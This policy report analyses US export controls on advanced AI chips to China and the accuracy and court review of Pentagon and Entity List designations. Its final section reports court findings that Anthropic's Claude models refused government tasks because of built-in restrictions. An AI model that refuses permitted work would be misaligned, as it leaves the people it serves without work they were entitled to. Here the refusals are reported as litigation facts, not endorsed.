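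TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16).

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. The exporter has to provide nine certifications. Several of them protect American customers, not national defense. The exporter must show, for example, that the sale will not delay US orders, and that China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product's total computing power as US customers have. Four certifications concern the people who will use the chips:

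- The chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No Entity List company is a party to the sale, and neither Entity List companies nor military end users will get remote access.
- The exporter has obtained a description of how the customer screens its own users, and has given it to BIS.
- The exporter has listed the intended remote users with a location, headquarters or ultimate parent in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
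- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has verified that the buyer or its renters will obey the military restriction. They must also not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS, or let military end users reach those models remotely.

Under these terms, a company on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, cannot take part in the sale or rent the chips afterward. The certifications do not mention the Pentagon's 1260H list, so a company on that list, such as Alibaba, can do both unless it is also a military end user.

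### Who checks the certifications

Most of the information about users comes from the customer, who wants the chips, and reaches the government through the exporter, who wants the sale.

| Subject of the certification | Where the information comes from | Outside check required before export |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Exporter | Tests by an independent US laboratory |
| Military use and listed parties | Exporter | None |
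| Screening of remote users | Customer | None |
| List of remote users | Customer or another party to the sale | None |
| Effect on US supply | Exporter | None |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. This is a sensible way to find out whether the chips are H200s or something faster, but it doesn't identify the buyer. The rule does not require a similarly independent body to check whether a cloud customer in Shenzhen works for the PLA.

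BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, using "any methods it deems appropriate". It could compare the list of remote users with intelligence reports or ask to inspect the data center. The rule does not require it to do either, and host governments sometimes block inspections. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. Officials could examine that many closely, but a single application can cover a great many chips in a data center with a great many users.

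The condition on sharing models is probably the most relevant to the PLA, whose contractors can download published models such as DeepSeek's. A developer that trained a model on rented H200s and then published the weights would be giving them to undisclosed users, so it would seem to need BIS's permission first. But the condition applies only if the buyer rents out computing power. As it is worded, a developer that bought H200s solely for its own use could publish the resulting model without breaking the condition.

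The January terms appear to remain in force. BIS listed no change to them in its summary of its next major chip rule, in November 2026.

### The headquarters test

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them, either by installing them in a data center it owns in another country or by renting them from someone else. US rules have treated these two arrangements very differently.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a license requirement based on the buyer's headquarters, effective November 17 of that year. It covers advanced chips for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an arms embargo, wherever the company operates. Selling these chips to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Norway therefore requires a license, even though Norway is an American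 ally.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration moved this requirement into a larger worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters then asked whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, said it had not. The bureau added that the guidance did not require genuine data center operators to stop using chips they already had.

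According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. BIS reasoned that the hardware stayed where it was and the customer received no controlled software or technology. A Chinese company that could not get a license to put a thousand chips in its own Norwegian data center could still rent a thousand identical chips from a Norwegian company.

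### The November 2026 rule

BIS restricted renting with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The rule is an interim final rule, meaning that it applied immediately while BIS took comments. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (Following an executive order, both documents use "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence.)

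BIS requires a license to ship advanced chips to a data center if the shipper has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a "significant" volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is itself an export. The restriction applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer is based, though *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as applying to data centers in embargoed countries.

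BIS also requires a license when a data center that bought its chips for local customers later takes on a Chinese one. The owner, the operator or another party responsible for the change must get the license. Data centers that already served such customers at a significant volume when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise, future exports to them may be restricted.

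Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) warns that BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have reason to object if BIS now treats those projects as violations.

### How much compute is "significant"

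BIS set the threshold at an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. Dividing that by one chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data center can make available before the requirement applies.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

A university laboratory in Beijing that rents 50 H200s for a protein study is far below the threshold, but a company developing a large language model could easily exceed it. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate at roughly the speed of an H200. At that rate, 760 H200s would take about five months (2.8 million ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours). A company could therefore stay within the threshold and slowly train a model close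 to the frontier of late 2024, but not one that competes with the best models of late 2026.

The count covers a single data center or a group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. On that description, a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of five unconnected data centers without any of them needing a license. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each data center can handle different users' requests on its own. The threshold therefore probably limits training more effectively than use, although BIS gave both as reasons for the rule.

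### Five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

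Under this provision, a company's nationality can determine whether it needs a license. An American cloud company can build a data center in Malaysia without one, but a Malaysian hospital group or a French cloud company has to apply. BIS made a finding about the country and did not need to make one about the hospital group. One reason for the exemption is that an American parent may be easier for BIS to question or punish, but having an American parent does not guarantee that a company knows who its renters are.

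The rule also makes headquarters matter more in chip manufacturing. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is a restricted data center chip unless the presumption can be overcome in one of the ways the regulations allow. BIS removed some of those ways for designers that are based in certain countries or have an ultimate parent based there. Without this change, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have a factory in a third country make them.

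No official total appears to exist for the chips that have reached China through intermediaries. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is the value of the deals, not of any diverted chips, so it shows only that a single intermediary can handle a very large volume.

### No finding of a military link

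BIS justified the November rule mainly on military and intelligence grounds, saying that large amounts of compute can train and run models capable of supporting weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and similar activities. But the license requirement applies whether or not BIS has evidence that a particular customer does any of these things or has a PLA contract, a tie to a ministry or a subsidiary in a fusion zone.

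The location of a customer's headquarters is much easier to prove than any of those links, because an official can usually find it in a company register or annual report. The Pentagon used a 23-page report to argue that WuXi AppTec was military-linked, and misread the evidence, but it could have established in one line that the company is based in Shanghai.

For the same reason, the requirement is much harder to contest. Alibaba can dispute the Pentagon's account of its relationship with SASAC in court, but it can't plausibly deny that its headquarters are in Hangzhou. A company would also remain covered by the rule if it proved that all its customers were civilian. It has no listing to appeal or accusation to answer, but it avoids the damage of being publicly called a military company, as WuXi was.

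The headquarters test is easy to apply mainly to companies that are open about who they are. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A startup could move its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore while its engineers and main investors stay in China, and the test may not cover it if no single Chinese company is its ultimate parent. A Chinese developer could also rent computing power through a Thai company that appears to be an ordinary customer. The rule covers this indirect access, but the data center has to discover the arrangement, which may be as difficult as discovering a military contract.

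### The same company under three policies

A license requirement is not a ban, so the way BIS reviews applications matters a great deal. Under the January terms and the November rule, the review policy for a Chinese cloud company that wants to use H200s depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Review policy |
|---|---|
| It installs them in its own data center in China | Case by case, if the exporter provides the January certifications |
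| It installs them in its own data center in Norway | Presumption of denial |
| It rents more than the threshold from a Norwegian company | Case by case |

The company, its headquarters and the chips are the same in every row. If the main danger were that the company might help the PLA, the first arrangement would seem the riskiest, because US officials have the least chance of inspecting a data center in China. The January certifications and the cap on volume may explain part of the difference in policy. BIS also said it considered commercial and technological leadership when it relaxed the policy for China, so these policies do not rank the arrangements by military risk alone.

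John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule in the House Select Committee on China's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). He said that the most advanced American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is roughly true of Nvidia's newest chips, which exceed the January limits, but not of the H200, which BIS may license for sale to China and which can still train a capable model.

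### The argument from military-civil fusion

The main argument for basing controls on where a company is headquartered is that military-civil fusion makes it pointless to sort Chinese buyers into military and civilian ones. An exporter cannot see whether a civilian company shares technology with the armed forces, and the sharing may begin years after the sale.

The argument is stronger for AI than for most goods. A phone factory would need new tools and workers to make missiles, but a finished AI model can be copied in minutes and adapted for a small fraction of its training cost. A civilian developer's models can therefore become useful to the PLA, as DeepSeek's have. Morrison Foerster describes US chip controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier models for both military and civilian purposes.

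Beijing's power to demand a company's help is a weaker reason to treat all Chinese companies alike. Beijing can use that power on both a video-game studio and a maker of satellite-analysis software, but it has much more reason to use it on the software maker. The fusion argument also does not explain the rule's full scope, since Johnson counts more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, among them Cuba, Libya and Sudan, and China's fusion policy has no bearing on organizations in those three.

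BIS itself treats the distinction between military and civilian use as at least partly workable. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", which retailers and social media companies use to choose the products or videos they show people, because they do not pose the same threat. Applying the exemption requires an end-use test, since someone has to establish what a Chinese customer is running on the chips and make sure it doesn't switch to something else. The same hardware can usually run both exempt and restricted workloads. The January terms for H200s also depend on exporters being able to tell military end users from civilian ones. If military-civil fusion makes that impossible, BIS should not rely on the certifications in those terms; otherwise, the case for covering every Chinese company is weaker.

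### What a broad rule costs

Under a headquarters rule, the online shop in Hangzhou and the target-recognition company in Chengdu both need a license, however they behave. A rule based on conduct gives a Chinese AI company some reason to turn down a PLA contract, because it could lose access to American chips by accepting. That reason is much weaker if the company needs a license either way, although a good record might still help its application.

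American suppliers and their customers in third countries also lose business. A data center operator in Malaysia may have to choose between a large Chinese customer and a reliable supply of Nvidia chips. Some Chinese customers will presumably turn to Chinese chips, which would give Chinese chipmakers more revenue. BIS says it wants to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and excluding legitimate customers works against that aim. These losses are hard to estimate, partly because BIS may grant many licenses or very few.

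The harm to cooperation may matter more, because the controls depend on other governments. BIS needs their permission to inspect data centers, and their customs and company records to trace shipments. Singapore, one of the five newly restricted countries, is reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Such threats may persuade a government to police its data centers, but they may also make it less willing to volunteer information about evasion, since admitting a problem could bring a penalty.

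The AI Diffusion Rule is a recent example of how these costs can defeat a control. It would have covered almost the whole world, and the Trump administration abandoned it before enforcement. Morrison Foerster says this happened amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The November rule is narrower. It requires licenses for customers from certain countries and for shipments to countries where BIS sees a special risk. This makes it easier to defend, but the same objection could return if the Commerce Secretary keeps adding countries.

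Evidence about a company's conduct can still matter after its headquarters have triggered the license requirement. In a case-by-case review, BIS could approve compute for the online shop and refuse it to the company in Chengdu. It would then have to judge whether each company works for the PLA, which it didn't need to know to require a license. For that, it would use the same procurement notices, ownership records and intelligence reports that officials use to put companies on lists. If BIS can't tell whether an unlisted company works for the PLA, the company can keep buying under a list-based rule but has to wait for a license under the headquarters rule.

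## Evidence, appeals and error rates compared

A headquarters test lets BIS require a license without knowing anything about a company's work. Officials need at least some evidence about a company to put it on a list. The lists differ in how much evidence they require and in who outside the agency can check that evidence.

| | Section 1260H list | Treasury list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Defense or a deputy | Secretary of the Treasury | End-User Review Committee, by majority vote |
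| Test | Company fits a definition based on ownership, affiliation or military-civil fusion | Company works, or has worked, in China's defense or surveillance sector, or has an ownership tie to one that does | Reasonable cause to believe the company acts, or may act, against US interests |
| Published reasons | A sentence or two per company | None for the first 59 companies | Often one sentence for several companies |
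| Advance notice | Required by the D.C. Circuit since August 2026, with exceptions | None in practice | None |
| Appeal within the government | Request to the Pentagon, with no deadline for an answer | Petition to the Treasury | Request to the committee, whose answer is final |
| Court review | Evidence, reasoning and procedure | Evidence, reasoning and procedure | Constitutional claims and extreme overreach only |
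| How a company gets off | The Pentagon removes it, sometimes after a court order | The Treasury removes it, or a court cancels the listing | Unanimous committee vote |

The MEU List has the same committee, voting rules and limits on court review as the Entity List, although its test is narrower.

### The heaviest restriction has the weakest review

Of these lists, the Entity List most restricts a company's purchases of advanced chips. A company on it needs a license that BIS now rarely grants, and judges generally will not check the facts behind the listing. A company on the 1260H list can still buy chips if the seller is willing and no other rule forbids the sale. It can also ask a judge to compare the Pentagon's claims with the sources behind them.

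Congress exempted export-control decisions from ordinary court review but did not exempt the 1260H list. Since Garcia's ruling for Hesai, companies facing a 1260H listing are also entitled to notice. Companies on the Entity List have no comparable protection, even though losing access to chips could hurt an AI developer far more than being barred from Pentagon contracts it wasn't seeking.

The 1971 liquor-store case behind the Hesai ruling resembles an Entity List entry more than a 1260H listing, because BIS also publishes a buyer's name and restricts sales to that buyer. A listed company with operations in the United States could make this argument, though a court might answer that a foreign company has no right to buy controlled American technology.

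Chips are hard to recover after a sale, which is a reason to restrict the company first and check the evidence soon afterward. But that doesn't justify having no outside check. As Moloney points out, Congress wrote that export controls should be "transparent" and "predictable". It gave listed companies no practical way to enforce those aims in court.

### What an error rate would measure

An error rate could mean the share of listed companies that do not belong on the list, the share of civilian companies that officials list by mistake, or the share of military suppliers that they miss. A list can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the Pentagon listed only Norinco, the state-owned tank maker, it would have no false listings but would miss every other military supplier.

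The error rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. The statute counts state ownership toward a listing, as in the case of China Three Gorges, so the 1260H list could be nearly perfect by its own legal test and still be a poor guide to which customers are military.

The accuracy of Entity List decisions is even harder to measure because the test for listing includes future risk, and a listing may itself prevent the sale that would have proved the committee right.

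### Eight contested designations

Lawsuits over the Pentagon's lists provide the best public evidence of mistakes. The table covers eight designations that seven companies have challenged. It is incomplete, since DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026) describes DJI as one of a growing number of Chinese companies contesting their listings.

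| Company and date of listing | Result by early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, January 2021 | Blocked in court, then removed | Legal misreading, weak evidence and missing reasoning |
| Luokung, January 2021 | Blocked in court; a new executive order later lifted the investment ban | Legal misreading and weak evidence |
| Hesai, January 2024 | Pentagon withdrew the listing and relisted Hesai the same day | Reported doubts about winning in court |
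| Hesai, October 2024 | Ruled unlawful but left in force | Faulty procedure |
| DJI, January 2025 | Mostly upheld; one finding sent back | No public explanation for that finding |
| WuXi AppTec, June 2026 | Blocked in court, then removed | Factual error |
| Alibaba, June 2026 | Pending | |
| CXMT, June 2026 | Pending | |

A legal misreading contributed to two of the Pentagon's losses, a factual error caused one, and faulty procedure caused another. The DJI ruling is harder to classify, because the Pentagon's redacted explanation may prove adequate.

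Political withdrawal does not clearly account for any of these results. Luokung's case comes closest. The company dropped its lawsuit after Joe Biden's order let Americans buy its shares, but a judge had already blocked the ban. Diplomacy has had more influence outside court, as with the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

Factual mistakes were more common than the table suggests, because they did not always decide the case. The Pentagon got Luokung's name wrong, misquoted the statute in Xiaomi's memo and implied that DJI's Shenzhen headquarters was in Xi'an. Including WuXi's misread ownership figure, four of the six designations with a result contained factual mistakes.

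A company can stay on the Pentagon's list even when judges reject most of the findings against it, because the Pentagon usually needs only one valid ground. Of the five findings about DJI, judges rejected three, have not finally decided one and upheld one, which was enough to keep DJI on the list. A judge also rejected all three findings about WuXi, but only provisionally, because the judge was predicting who would win. Four of the six rejected findings contained plain factual errors, including all three about WuXi and the one that placed DJI in a fusion zone.

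### Why the tally is not an error rate

The Pentagon did not win outright on any of the six challenged designations that have a result. Companies choose whether to sue, so these results do not establish that most of the 188 entities on the list were wrongly included. A company with a PLA contract has little reason to pay lawyers to dispute its military ties, and a company with few American customers may not care about the label.

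The share of lawsuits that companies win can be a misleading guide to the share of designations that are unlawful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 18 of the 188 designations are unlawful. Six of those 18 companies sue, but only two of the other 170 do. If courts decide every case correctly, companies win six of the eight lawsuits, or 75 percent, although fewer than 10 percent of the designations are unlawful.

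A company's victory does not show that its listing was false. Hesai won on procedure, the Pentagon reserved the right to relist WuXi, and the ten removals in June 2026 did not concern military ties. No court in any of the contested cases has issued a final judgment that the company falls outside the definition.

Losing a challenge is equally weak evidence that a company works for the military, since a tax break could have been enough to support the finding that DJI failed to overturn.

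The lawsuits also leave out missed companies altogether, because no company sues to get onto the list.

### A worked example

The following numbers are also invented. They do not estimate the accuracy of any real list.

Suppose officials screen 2,000 technology companies, 10 percent of which supply the military. Their method identifies 40 percent of the suppliers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other companies. Assume the legal test is whether a company supplies the military, so listing any company that does not is an error.

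Of the 2,000 companies, 200 (10%) are military suppliers. Officials find 80 of these (40%) and wrongly flag 36 of the 1,800 civilian companies (2%). About 31% of the 116 names on the resulting list are therefore wrong, and 120 suppliers are missing.

Now suppose that only 1 percent of the companies are suppliers, but the method is exactly as good as before.

| | 10% are suppliers | 1% are suppliers |
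|---|---|---|
| Suppliers among the 2,000 companies | 200 | 20 |
| Correct labels | 80 | 8 |
| False labels | 36 | About 40 |
| Missed suppliers | 120 | 12 |
| Share of labels that are false | 31% | 83% |

The list becomes much less accurate because officials are now screening far more civilian companies and far fewer suppliers. With so many civilian companies, wrongly flagging even 2 percent of them adds many names to the list by mistake.

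Bayes' rule gives the same answer more directly. The method is 20 times as likely to flag a supplier as a civilian company (40% ÷ 2%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a company is a supplier by 20. If the odds start at 1 to 9, a flag raises them to 20 to 9. If they start at 1 to 99, a flag raises them to only 20 to 99, so the company is still probably civilian.

The same ratio applies to individual pieces of evidence. Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI should hardly have changed the odds, because its competitors were investing in them too. A contract to build targeting software for the PLA should raise the odds enormously, because a civilian company would almost never have one. A tie to China's industry ministry is probably much closer in weight to Xiaomi's investment than to such a contract.

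Choosing carefully which companies to screen also helps. PLA suppliers make up a much larger share of the companies that bid on PLA tenders than of Chinese technology companies in general. Officials who start with the bidders will make fewer false listings with the same method, but they will miss suppliers whose contracts are secret.

### Broader definitions and earlier hearings

Congress broadened the 1260H definition in December 2024. A broader definition can catch more suppliers, but it usually also produces more false labels. Suppose a broader version of the method in the example finds 80 percent of suppliers instead of 40 percent, but wrongly flags 10 percent of civilian companies instead of 2 percent.

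If 10 percent of the companies are suppliers, officials now find 160 of them and wrongly label 180 civilian companies. That is 80 more correct labels and 144 more false ones, or 1.8 more false labels for each additional supplier found. This could be reasonable if the list controls chips that might go to a weapons program. If only 1 percent are suppliers, officials add eight correct labels and about 158 false ones, or roughly 20 false labels for each additional supplier, which is much harder to defend.

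When Congress adds "affiliated with SASAC" to the definition, listing a civilian company with that tie becomes correct under the law. The measured rate of false listings could then fall even as the list becomes less useful for finding military suppliers.

Letting companies respond before they are listed could reduce false labels without narrowing the definition. Under the original method, when 10 percent of companies are suppliers, the list has 80 correct labels and 36 false ones. If the responses persuade officials to drop half of the false labels and 5 percent of the correct ones, 76 correct labels and 18 false ones remain, and the share that are false falls from 31 to 19 percent. If suppliers were much better at persuading officials than this example assumes, the benefit could disappear.

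When 1 percent of the companies supply the military, a company flagged by the original method has about a one-in-six chance of being a supplier. An official could arguably have "reasonable cause" to list it on those odds, but could not say that it probably supplies the military. The legal standards do not require officials to calculate these odds.

### How to measure the real rate

An audit could estimate the Pentagon's error rate without relying on lawsuits. Reviewers from outside the office that wrote the reports, with clearance to read classified evidence, would check each claim in a random sample of files against its source. For each error, they would record whether the designation could stand without the affected claim. They would also look for independent evidence of military work, since a report can accurately describe a harmless relationship.

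Suppose the reviewers examined 50 of the 188 files and found that five designations could not be justified after the corrections. The estimated error rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 20 percent. Even this rough estimate would be more informative than the lawsuits, because the reviewers, not the companies, would have chosen the cases.

To estimate how many military-linked companies the government had missed, the reviewers would have to start with a sample of military suppliers and count how many it had listed. Public procurement records provide one such sample, although they omit secret contracts. The reviewers could fill some of the gaps with classified intelligence and publish only the totals.

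The same kind of audit would work for the Entity List, and it would not require Congress to let companies sue or require officials to reveal their sources to a suspected smuggler. Neither the Pentagon nor BIS appears to have published one.

### The European Union's standard

European Union courts demand more evidence for sanctions listings than American courts do for either list. The leading case, *Kadi II*, concerned Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed in 2001 for alleged ties to al-Qaeda. The EU froze Kadi's assets because of the UN listing. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled that decision because Kadi had not had a chance to answer the evidence. EU officials sent him a summary of the UN's reasons and listed him again later that year.

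In July 2013 the court ruled for Kadi a second time. It held that a listing needs a "sufficiently solid factual basis" and that judges must check whether at least one adequate reason is substantiated. If the listed person contests a reason, EU officials must show that it is well founded. The person does not have to prove a negative, such as never having financed terrorism. Kadi had answered the allegations in detail, and the officials had no evidence for those specific enough to answer.

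Under the American substantial evidence standard, a judge asks whether a reasonable official could have reached the conclusion. Under *Kadi II*, the judge checks whether the facts support the conclusion and can ask officials for more information. If that information is secret, the judge can decide whether the listed person should see it or a summary of it, and how much weight to give evidence that the person could not answer.

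This is still far from the proof needed for a criminal conviction. In a 2015 case about Issam Anbouba, a Syrian businessman, the same court accepted circumstantial evidence as long as it was specific and consistent enough to show a sufficient link to the Syrian government.

In later cases over Russia's war in Ukraine, the EU's General Court ruled against sanctions listings that lacked sufficient evidence. In 2023 it annulled the listing of Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. EU officials had called her the owner of one of his group's companies, but she had not owned it since 2017, and a family relationship was not enough by itself. In 2024 the court ruled for the Russian businessmen Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman because officials had not adequately substantiated any of the reasons for their original listings. Both men stayed under sanctions because the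 ruling did not cover later EU decisions. Hesai likewise won its appeal but stayed on the Pentagon's list.

WuXi would presumably have won under either standard, because the Pentagon had misread its sources. The choice of standard would matter more for DJI. Garcia let the Pentagon infer that DJI received subsidies. An EU judge might have asked for evidence of an actual payment once DJI denied receiving one. The EU judge might also have asked whether a state investor still held shares in DJI, instead of relying on a database entry that DJI disputed.

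Under the stricter standard, officials may be unable to list a real military supplier if their best evidence would expose an informant, or if they have only good circumstantial evidence and a court finds it too thin. There would then be fewer false listings but more missed companies. Freezing assets, as in the EU cases, is also much harsher than banning Pentagon contracts and may justify more demanding review. The same reasoning applies to some extent to the Entity List, because a company that cannot buy chips may be unable to stay in business.

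### The Anthropic designation

Two American courts reached different results in 2026 about a security label that the Pentagon had put on Anthropic, an American company. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude AI models since 2024. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two procurement laws. The designation did not allege ties to a foreign military.

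| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defense code | Section 4713 of the procurement code |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Evidence | No articulable basis to suspect sabotage | "Ample support" for a security risk |
| Notice | Due before the designation | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
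| Free speech | Retaliation for criticizing the government | Exclusion for refusing a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read Section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The Pentagon gave its whole rationale in a four-page memo written one business day after Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced the designation. In the memo, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access models after the Pentagon deployed them. The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tested each model before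 using it, and found no evidence that the company would sabotage one.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the *Changji Esquel* opinion, accepted the Pentagon's concern about Claude's reliability under Section 4713. Anthropic acknowledged that it built restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

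The different wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. A supplier can be a risk under Section 4713 without being an adversary, which makes that law easier for the Pentagon to satisfy. Section 4713 also lets officials delay notice when they find an urgent security need. Lin relied on the Hesai ruling in requiring notice first, and found that the government had shown no urgency.

The judges also gave different weight to similar evidence. Katsas treated Claude's refusals of government tasks as support for the Pentagon's concern. Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

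These two rulings would add one win and one loss to a tally of the government's record, although both concern the same company and dispute. The tally of Pentagon listings has a similar weakness, because it combines cases under Section 1237 with cases under two versions of Section 1260H.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) discussed the company's chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*
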